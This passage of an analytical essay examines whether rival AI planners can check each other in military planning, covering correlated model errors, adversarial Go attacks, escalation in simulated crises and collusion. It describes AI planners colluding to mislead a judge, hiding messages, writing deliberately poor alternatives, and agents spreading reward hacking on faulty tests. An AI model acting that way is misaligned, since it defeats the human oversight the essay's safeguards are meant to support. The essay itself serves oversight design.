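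This is a shared error, a mistake that two systems make on the same case more often than independent systems would. A staff that saw two rival planners agree about the bridge would probably feel reassured, but the more often the planners make the same mistakes, the less reassuring their agreement should be.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two planners each get a proportion p of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a proportion p² of the questions. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the proportion is

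p² + ρp(1 − p).

At a correlation of 0, an error by one planner doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong too, while at a correlation of 1 they are wrong on exactly the same questions. The table shows the results for two planners that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both planners wrong | Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | Share of one planner's errors that the other exposes |
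|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 3.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 8.1% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

If two planners are each right 90% of the time, an answer they agree on is right almost 99% of the time when their errors are independent, but only about 92% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.75. Disagreement is more dependable evidence, because if two planners answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong, whatever the correlation.

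A similar formula covers larger groups. If n forecasters have errors of similar size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts helps only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.3 in this case.

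*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven families. The models judged questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while panels of people scored 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong on 51, when fewer than one such failure would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings that most people don't share, but the models would still be alike in choosing them.

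Kohli found that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one set of questions and clearly better on the other two. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, the panel beat every individual judge, even though its 21 judges counted as only about 2.6 independent votes. A vote among similar judges can still remove some individual mistakes, but the majority can also outvote a judge who is much better than the rest.

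### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program gave the right output in more than 99% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

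About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, several students who had to check whether three points lay on a straight line forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs from both universities shared faults, as did the program by the student with the most experience of such systems. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

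Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. A recent repeat of the experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports the original finding. It gave the same task to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, when 115 were expected.

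The overlap remained when the company or the language changed. Of the pairs of programs from different agents where both sometimes failed, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed the unusual failures but left the common ones. A staff with three planners could expect a similar result. The vote would protect it from one planner's misreading of the map, but not from an error that two of them had learned.

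The programmers also shared a specification, and Ron and colleagues traced some failures to ambiguous wording in it. Planners similarly share the commander's order. If the order does not mention the radar, three planners with nothing else in common might all remove its guards.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

There is worrying evidence that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time.

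More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Coming from the same company added about two percentage points to this agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation, a typical difference between models, added more than five. This may be partly because strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall mostly on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

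Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, called CAPA. It starts from the probability that two models give the same answer, then corrects for how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 91%, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

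Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct but a larger, more accurate Llama model only 67% correct. So if a weaker AI model judges a debate between planners, the staff needs to know how closely the judge resembles each planner. A judge that shares the northern planner's mistaken belief about bridges will probably accept that planner's argument, even if the southern planner objects.

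Forecasting is closer to what a military planner does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models, for probabilities on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and the figure of 1.2 forecasters comes from this result. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between people's errors was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

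The figure of 0.77 overstates how far the models shared false beliefs. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and guess independently, typically 20 points above or below 50%. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. Better evidence of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

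### Why a different developer may not help

The obvious remedy is to buy the second planner from another company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests how much this helps when two models judge the same claims. It covers 15 models from five families and counts how often both models in a pair accept the same false claim. Its main comparison uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

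Pairs of models from the same family had an error correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, this share was slightly higher across families. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% among individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

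The general version of the earlier formula explains the result. If the two models have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A lower correlation reduces only the second term. If the more distinctive model also makes more mistakes, the first term grows and can cancel the benefit.

Apart from the two programming experiments, no two of these studies measured quite the same thing, as the table shows.

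| Study | Measure of similarity | Result | Value if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Tests in which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | About 126 |
| Ron and colleagues | The same | 429 | 115 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement beyond what accuracy explains | Rises with capability | 0 |
| Kohli | Correlation between being right or wrong | 0.33–0.39 | 0 |
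| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation between accepting false claims | 0.26–0.36 | 0 |
| Spiro | Correlation between forecast minus outcome | 0.77 | Well above 0 |

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and only ten of those questions are the same for both. Their errors are independent, so the correlation is 0. But if they give the same wrong answer to all ten, Kim and colleagues' measure is 100%. On yes-or-no questions it is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

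Joint failures were about four times the expected number in the AI programming experiment, compared with ten times in the student experiment. This difference doesn't show that AI agents are more diverse than students, because the expected number depends on how many programs there are and how often each one fails. When Ron and colleagues looked at each programming language separately, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times the expected number.

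Only the correlations between right and wrong answers can be used directly in the formula for two reviewers. They were measured on the test questions, and nobody has measured one for military plans.

### A blind spot that better play did not remove

Research on the board game Go suggests that planners that train by competing can still share a weakness, even though each has every reason to exploit the other's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it lost to human amateurs.

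It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger just one move before the capture. KataGo had been public since 2019 and widely used, but apparently nobody had exploited this weakness before.

Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and should almost never beat a superhuman program. People provided stronger evidence by learning the trick and using it to beat both programs, as well as two others, FineArt and Sai. If KataGo and Leela Zero debated whether such a ring was safe, both might rate it safe, and a judge who trusted their agreement would be wrong.

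KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training, which protected it from the original attacker. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two more defences. First they trained KataGo through nine rounds of new attacks. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended version, still won 81% of games when that version searched only moderately far ahead. The defended version was much harder to beat when it searched further.

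Tseng and colleagues then built a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual type of neural network. It still lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it, so the usual type of network was not the cause. They suspect self-play, the training method the programs share, in which a program plays against itself. In self-play the opponent has the same habits, so it never builds the position that would expose the weakness.

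Two AI military planners that learned by fighting simulated wars against copies of themselves could share a weakness because their training was similar. The weakness would probably not show up when they fought each other. An enemy would have good reason to look for it, so a red cell should too, perhaps by training an AI system solely to defeat the planners' plans.

### Common tendencies in simulated crises

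Planners can also prefer the same strategies, which is harder to call a mistake. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had language models run simulated countries. Most of the models escalated, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races with each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Across 329 turns, no model chose to make concessions or withdraw, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

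But the models also had distinct styles. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. Two planners can therefore disagree strongly about when and how hard to attack and still overlook the same alternative. In the port example, both might fail to suggest negotiating a truce to evacuate the garrison, and a judge who could choose only between their plans would never consider it.

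How alike models are also depends on the subject. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios. On whether to escalate a crisis, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, and the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%. No pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, but this may be partly because only 25 scenarios covered that question, compared with 76 on escalation.

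Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a stereotype the models share or a reasonable judgement about North Korea's position, and there was no way to tell which from the experiment, because its scenarios had no correct answers. A staff would face the same problem if its AI planners all recommended a more aggressive response than its officers expected.

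Asking one planner several times doesn't produce independent advice either. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the prompts. Every answer would come from a system with the same training and blind spots, even though the variation would look like a range of opinion.

### A common mistake or a common purpose

All these studies measured wrong answers or strategic preferences, and none looked for hidden purposes. Two planners could acquire the same hidden purpose. Their developers might have started from the same base model, trained one planner on text the other had written, or used data that someone had tampered with. Any of these could happen even if the planners came from different companies.

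A shared mistake is easier to correct than a shared purpose, because a new survey of the bridge should correct both planners, but no single fact would remove a purpose they share. A shared purpose should also push many free choices in the same direction, while mistakes about bridges and fuel would sometimes help the radar and sometimes harm it. An innocent habit can also produce a consistent pattern, so the staff would still need to test the planners on problems with no radar.

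A shared purpose would undermine two of the checks that depend on a rival. To judge whether a choice is suspicious, the staff needs to know how often an honest planner would make it. If the staff uses the rivals as examples of honest planning, and the rivals also remove the radar's guards, the choice will look normal. Even ten such choices would then be weak evidence of a hidden purpose, just as they are when honest planners have strong habits.

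The substitution test would also be weaker, because no rival would volunteer a plan that protected the radar. The staff could order one, but a planner with the hidden purpose might deliberately write a poor version to exaggerate the drawbacks of protecting the radar. At least one alternative should therefore come from people or from much simpler planning software, even if it is less polished. Two planners could protect a common purpose this way without any contact, and deliberate cooperation would be a further danger.

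### What diversity costs in skill

A more distinctive reviewer is often less capable. The table compares five possible reviewers, assuming that the first planner is wrong on 10% of claims. The first two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Second reviewer | Its error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Reviewer wrongly disputes a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
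| AI from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| AI from another family, equally good | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| AI from another family, weaker | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| Person, much weaker | 30% | 0.10 | 4.4% | 25.6% |
| Person, much weaker but fully independent | 30% | 0 | 3.0% | 27.0% |

An equally accurate planner from another family would be worth having, but if its error rate were 15% instead of 10%, the benefit would disappear and the staff would spend more time on false objections. It makes sense to look first for a second planner that is nearly as accurate as the first, and then to prefer a different developer if the candidates are equally accurate. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them.

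A different architecture can also reduce skill. The vision-transformer Go program took longer to train than the usual type, played worse with the same amount of search, and still had the blind spot. Different training seems more promising, but it also has a drawback. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared ways of training AI agents for a card game. One type played nearly 60% of its later training games against fixed opponents instead of earlier versions of itself. It did better than the other types against all four outside opponents, but finished near the bottom when the trained agents played each other. A headquarters that chose planners by having them compete against each other would have rejected the one that did best against outside opponents.

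Planners could also work from different evidence. One might use the old bridge survey while another estimates the bridge's strength from photographs alone. The second estimate would probably be less accurate, but it would not repeat the survey's mistake. Planners know less when the staff withholds sources from them, so this method is best reserved for the few facts on which the whole plan depends.

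Giving planners different objectives would address errors that come from the commander's order. Two officers could write the order separately, and the staff could compare the versions before any planner saw them. If only one version mentioned the radar, the staff would notice the omission. Knight and Leveson describe a software project that compared two specifications this way. In another project they mention, one person wrote all three specifications, so only the wording was independent. However, planners working from different orders may solve slightly different problems, which makes their plans harder to compare.

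### Testing planners for shared errors

A staff could measure how alike its planners are by giving them the same problems with known answers, such as fuel consumption or how long past convoys took, and counting the cases in which both are wrong. Overall agreement is a poor guide, because two good planners agree mostly because both are right.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no known answers. The staff asks each planner about two opposite claims, such as "the bridge can carry the heaviest vehicles" and "the bridge cannot carry the heaviest vehicles". If both planners accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and the method could prove an error rate of between 2% and 11%. It would find fewer errors in a good planner, because a planner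 that has learned to be consistent will, when it is wrong, accept the false claim and reject the true one, and the staff cannot distinguish this from a correct answer.

Averages can also hide the cases that matter. Two planners might have a low error correlation over a thousand supply questions yet still both be certain to misjudge the same bridge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) similarly argues that, on a panel of AI judges, an extra check is useful when one vote could change the result, but an average measure of independence does not show when that is. A staff should therefore measure error overlap separately for the kinds of claim that could change its decision.

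This kind of testing does not work for rare disasters. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. To be 95% confident that two planners fail together in fewer than one campaign in a thousand, a staff would need about 3,000 realistic test campaigns without a single joint failure.

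Engineers also treat a disagreement between separate versions as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. A commander could likewise pause when two planners disagree about the bridge. Stopping a train is usually safe, but delaying a relief column may mean losing the port. If both planners make the same mistake, there is also no disagreement to warn the commander.

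### People as the odd ones out

Human reviewers would probably make many more mistakes than a superhuman planner, but at least some would be different. The clearest example is the Go attack, whose rings fooled programs that no professional could beat, even though Tseng and colleagues note that people easily learn to spot the danger. Similarly, a young engineer who had driven across the bridge might catch an error that every planner had learned from the same survey. On average the engineer would be a much worse judge of the plan than the planners, so the staff should ask the engineer about the bridge rather than the whole campaign.

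People are not fully independent of the models either, because the models learned from human writing. Spiro compared the topics on which the three models were most biased with those on which human forecasters had been biased before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87, but there were only five topics and the similarity disappeared in later questions. If the pattern is real, officers and AI planners could share mistaken ideas about how sieges usually end.

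Reviewers may become less independent as they use AI more. Spiro tested whether forecasters had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared and found no shift beyond what new information could explain, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. A headquarters could keep a few reviewers who do not plan with AI every day. They would know less about what the AI planners can do, and would probably object to some good ideas because the ideas were unfamiliar.

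## Whether rival planners would really oppose each other

A rival planner might detect that the radar is unguarded and withhold this from the judge. If leaving the radar exposed also served the southern planner's goals, that planner could criticize the northern plan's timetable, lose the debate and never mention the missing guards. Cooperation between supposed rivals to mislead the judge is called collusion. The planners could collude without communicating if each could predict what the other would do.

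### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Debate theory assumes a zero-sum game, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens. One player can gain only if the other loses, so no deal between them could benefit both. If the winner of a debate gets 1 point and the loser gets 0, and neither planner cares about anything else, each has reason to raise any fault in the other's plan that the judge will count against it.

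Planners may also care about what happens after the verdict, as in the model of debate by Holland and colleagues. If winning is worth 1 point to each planner and exposing the radar is worth 3, the southern planner gets 3 points by staying silent and losing, but only 1 by speaking up and winning. The northern planner gets 4 points if its rival stays silent and 0 if it speaks up. Both planners therefore do better when the southern planner stays silent, although this leaves the commander worse off.

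A commander who loses confidence in AI planning might withdraw both planners. Each would then get 0 points, so both would gain by hiding any fault that might discredit AI planners in general.

Planners that will debate more than once can gain by trading wins if they value the debates differently. For example, the northern planner might value winning the port debate at 5 points and a later debate about a supply depot at 1, while the southern planner values them the other way round. If they are equally skilled and compete honestly, each can expect 3 points from the two debates. If each deliberately loses the debate it cares less about, both get 5. Trading gains them nothing if only the number of wins matters, because the total stays the same.

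Developers can base a planner's training rewards only on the judge's verdict, not on what happens afterwards, and avoid pairing the same planners repeatedly. These measures make the training game closer to zero-sum, but training may still give the planner goals other than the reward.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that superintelligent systems would not inevitably collude, and repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In his proposal, some AI systems compete to write plans, others compete to find problems in them, and people choose among the plans. He expects collusion to be harder in a large group where a single defector can ruin the scheme. He also expects it to be harder if the systems have different histories and goals, cannot communicate freely, make each decision separately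 and know little about their situation.

Developers already have practical reasons to create most of these conditions. For example, varied critics find more mistakes, and a model that does not change between tasks gives more stable results. Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, replied that twenty systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if that left them all better off. Each could predict how the others reason, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. Their goals could differ, as long as they were not exact opposites. People could not join the bargain because they could not predict the systems well enough. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also argues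 that such systems would ally with each other, despite the hope that people could play them off against one another.

Much of the dispute is about how sure each planner could be that the others would stay silent. Suppose a planner gets 10 points if everyone keeps the radar secret, but loses 20 if it stays silent and another planner exposes the scheme. If it exposes the scheme itself, it gets 4 points whatever the others do. With one rival, staying silent is the better choice only if the rival is more than 80% likely to stay silent too. With nineteen rivals, all of them must stay silent, so if they decide independently, each must be at least 98.8% likely to do so.

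Yudkowsky thinks very capable systems could be that certain of each other. Drexler would deny them the information they needed, but a sufficiently capable system might infer it from very little. Nobody has shown that separately built planners could predict each other this well, or that a developer could prevent them from doing so.

The 98.8% figure also depends on the planners deciding independently. Twenty copies of one planner would tend to make the same choice, so adding copies would do little to disrupt a scheme. Drexler accepts that for some purposes a staff should treat several copies as a single source of information. This complicates debate, because Irving and colleagues suggested using copies to keep the two sides equally capable.

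Others in the discussion suggested giving some systems the goal of defeating the rest. Yudkowsky agreed that a system might defect from a partner with exactly opposite goals, but doubted that developers could install goals so precisely. One participant replied that reversing a goal is mathematically easy. Reversing a reward score is easy, but the system would still have to learn the reversed goal in training. Developers also cannot reverse a purpose they do not know about.

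The same participant argued that systems with different long-term goals would eventually fight over the same resources, so any alliance would be temporary. But even a temporary alliance could do serious harm. Two systems that both wanted control would each rather have an even chance of getting it than see both shut down. Likewise, two planners that would later fight over the radar could work together to mislead the commander this week.

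Another reply was that people would stop using a system caught deceiving them. That should make collusion risky, but only if the staff can confirm an accusation. They can easily check whether the radar has guards, but a planner may gain nothing by making an accusation the staff cannot follow.

Adding critics helps prevent collusion if any one of them can raise the alarm, but not if the staff acts only on a majority vote. When one critic is enough, keeping the radar secret requires silence from every critic able to expose it. One reader doubted that larger groups make collusion harder, noting that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle can more easily produce enough plotters for a coup. But a coup is different because it can succeed without everyone's support.

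A debate usually has only two sides. One researcher who accepted Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups still expected that, as players became more capable, they would almost certainly collude in an unrestricted two-player debate. Drexler makes a good case that collusion is not inevitable, but a debate between two planners would meet few of his conditions for avoiding it unless the staff created them.

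### How opposed the advisers must be

Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from advisers who have their own interests. They usually assume that each adviser acts alone, so their results show what opposed interests can achieve if the advisers don't collude.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered advisers who give a decision-maker verifiable information. As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the key condition in *Competition in Persuasion*, the decision-maker learns all the facts if, whatever they are, at least one adviser wants them known. Suppose both planners have a genuine survey of the northern bridge and can withhold it but not alter it. If the survey shows that the bridge is strong enough, the northern planner will produce it, and otherwise the southern planner will, so the commander learns the truth either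 way. But if both planners want the radar exposed, neither will mention the missing guards.

A sceptical commander might not need a rival planner to learn about the bridge. The commander could demand the survey and treat a refusal as proof that the bridge is weak, so the northern planner would have reason to produce any favourable survey. This works only if the commander knows that the survey exists and which way the planner is biased. Milgrom and Roberts found that a well-informed and sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition, but that competition is generally not enough for one who is neither. Decision-makers need less knowledge and sophistication when the competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed. A commander with an opaque plan does not know which facts to demand, and so depends heavily on the planners' interests being opposed.

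*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies biased experts. Its result is easiest to see when nobody can check what the experts say. Suppose the column needs between 0 and 1,000 troops, every number is equally likely, and only the planners know the right one. The northern planner always wants to send 100 more than necessary. If the commander asked this planner for an exact number and believed the answer, the planner would exaggerate.

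The commander can instead ask only whether the right number is above or below 300, and send 650 or 150 troops accordingly. When the right number is 300, the planner wants 400, which is equally far from both options. It prefers 150 when the right number is lower and 650 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. The commander's typical error (the root mean square) falls from 289 troops without advice to 176 with the planner's answer.

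The commander could also consult a rival planner that wants to send 100 troops too few. The northern planner then says whether the right number is above 200, and the rival says whether it is above 800. The commander sends 100, 500 or 900 troops, depending on their answers. Neither planner can gain by lying if the other tells the truth, and the typical error falls to 139.

Krishna and Morgan proved that consulting two experts in turn always helps if their biases are opposed, and never helps if both are biased in the same direction. In the example, a second planner that also wanted too many troops would have no reason to correct the first one's exaggeration. When biases are opposed, allowing rebuttals can bring out the whole truth, which is another reason to let planners answer each other.

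Competition can also reduce what a decision-maker learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each of which can reveal how well its drug works or keep quiet. Half of customers always buy the drug that looks better, while the rest buy it only if they think it will probably work for them. If both companies reveal, each sells to 34% of customers. If neither does, each sells to 25%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so both keep quiet.

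If each company could reveal facts about the other's drug, it would gain by doing so, and between them the companies could reveal everything. In the port example, the southern planner would therefore need access to the northern plan, its data and its simulations. The commander might learn less from a contest in which each planner only promotes its own road than from a joint report.

Advisers can be useful even if their goals are not exact opposites. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults several AI advisers, each favouring its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors an adviser, the advisers' biases can cancel out. More generally, if the user's goals roughly match some weighted average of the advisers' goals, then under further conditions the user can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser.

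The same condition limits collusion over a single plan. If the commander's goals exactly match a weighted average of the planners' goals, any change that makes the plan worse for the commander also makes it worse for at least one planner. Suppose the commander loses 1 point if the radar is exposed. Both planners share that loss, but exposure also gives one planner 20 points and takes another 20 from the other. The first planner then gains 19 points overall and the second loses 21, so the second has reason to object. If exposure instead gave the second planner 10 points on top of the shared loss, both planners would benefit, and no weighted average of their goals would match the commander's.

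The planners' hidden purposes must oppose each other on the decision in question, not merely differ, and a staff that does not know those purposes cannot check whether they do. Collina and colleagues tested the idea by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under up to 100 variations of one prompt. A weighted combination of the judgements matched the target better than any single variation, but the researchers knew the target in advance.

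### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

The economic models assume that each adviser looks after its own interests, but today's AI agents may copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid told them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

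The teammate's example explains only part of the increase from 7%. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted, and 44% of lone agents cheated after reading that sentence alone. When Vaid planted cheats in the record, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%, which is a fairer measure of the example's effect.

Rejecting the cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. These results come from the same OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

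This was imitation rather than collusion. The agents were teammates, so they were not competing, and none of them needed another's help or silence. The cheats were also visible in the record. Vaid offers two explanations, that agents took the "accepted" label as permission and that they saw a working method in the code. An agent could copy for either reason without considering what its teammate would do next. A colluding planner, by contrast, stays silent because it expects its rival to do the same.

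Imitation could still weaken a debate. A critic that saw several approved plans with unguarded radars might come to treat unguarded radars as acceptable and stop objecting. The staff could test for this by hiding the earlier plans from the critic. If it was only imitating, it should start objecting again, but if it was colluding, it might stay silent.

The timing of a critic's objection also matters. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. A staff should therefore collect objections before the commander approves anything.

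Critics may not raise the alarm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading through a swarm of agents, with no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it. This may be because the agents that joined in were already looking for ways to cheat. Drexler's argument requires one of twenty critics to speak up, and this case is still a reason not to assume that one will.

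Developers also have reasons to train agents to cooperate. *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that training AI systems to work together on large programming tasks makes it unnatural to expect them not to cooperate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that debaters who oppose each other can be worse for learning than debaters who cooperate. A planner trained for teamwork might not oppose a rival with determination just because a military staff told it to, though neither work shows that current planners would collude.

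### Making collusion harder

The most basic safeguard is to use planners from separate developers. Such planners are not copies of each other and are less likely to share a hidden purpose, though they may still be alike. The planners should also have no private channel, so that every message between them goes through the debate record, where the staff can read it. They could still hide messages in their wording, or collude without exchanging anything if they can predict each other.

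Using fresh copies, which start each debate with no memory of earlier ones, makes it harder for a planner to let its rival win one debate in return for winning a later one. It may also limit imitation of earlier cheating. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. But a fresh copy keeps everything it learned in training, including any hidden purpose.

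A staff or developer could also reward confirmed exposures. In the example with the secret worth 10 points, a reward of 12 for exposing it would make exposure the better choice whatever the rival did. Yudkowsky's argument requires that collusion leave both planners better off, and it no longer would if both could earn the reward. Rewarding only confirmed faults discourages false accusations, but the planners could take turns planting harmless faults for each other to find. Taking the reward from the exposed planner's score would remove the gain from doing this, though no reward would deter a planner that cared only about the radar.

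Yudkowsky's argument implies that a human red team helps. If people cannot predict advanced planners well enough to join their bargain, the planners cannot count on an officer to stay silent as part of it. An officer who noticed the unguarded radar would have every reason to report it, but would have to notice it without the planners' help.

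## What a review's verdict is worth to a commander

Suppose an officer does notice the radar, and the red team warns the commander that the northern plan may have a hidden purpose. Red teams will sometimes flag honest plans and sometimes pass plans that have a hidden purpose, so the commander needs to know how often each mistake happens. The detection rate is the share of plans with a hidden purpose that the review flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest plans that it flags.

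### One warning, or one clean review

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of plans have a hidden purpose, and that the review flags 60% of those and 20% of honest plans. Out of 1,000 plans, it would flag 30 of the 50 with a hidden purpose and 190 of the 950 honest ones. Only 30 of the 220 warnings would be correct, so a warning raises the probability of a hidden purpose from 5% to about 14%. The review would pass the other 780 plans, including 20 with a hidden purpose, so a clean review lowers the probability to about 2.6%.

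A second review with the same rates helps only if the reviewers judge independently.

| Results of two reviews | Probability of a hidden purpose if the reviewers are independent | Probability if the second merely repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| Two warnings | 32% | 14% |
| One warning, one clean | 7% | Cannot happen |
| Two clean | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Most real pairs of reviewers would fall between these columns, because they share training, sources or lunch.

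The results also depend on the 5% starting figure, which is again only a placeholder. If only 1% of plans had a hidden purpose, one warning would raise the probability to about 3%. If 20% did, one warning would raise it to 43%.

### Rates from research audits and lie detectors

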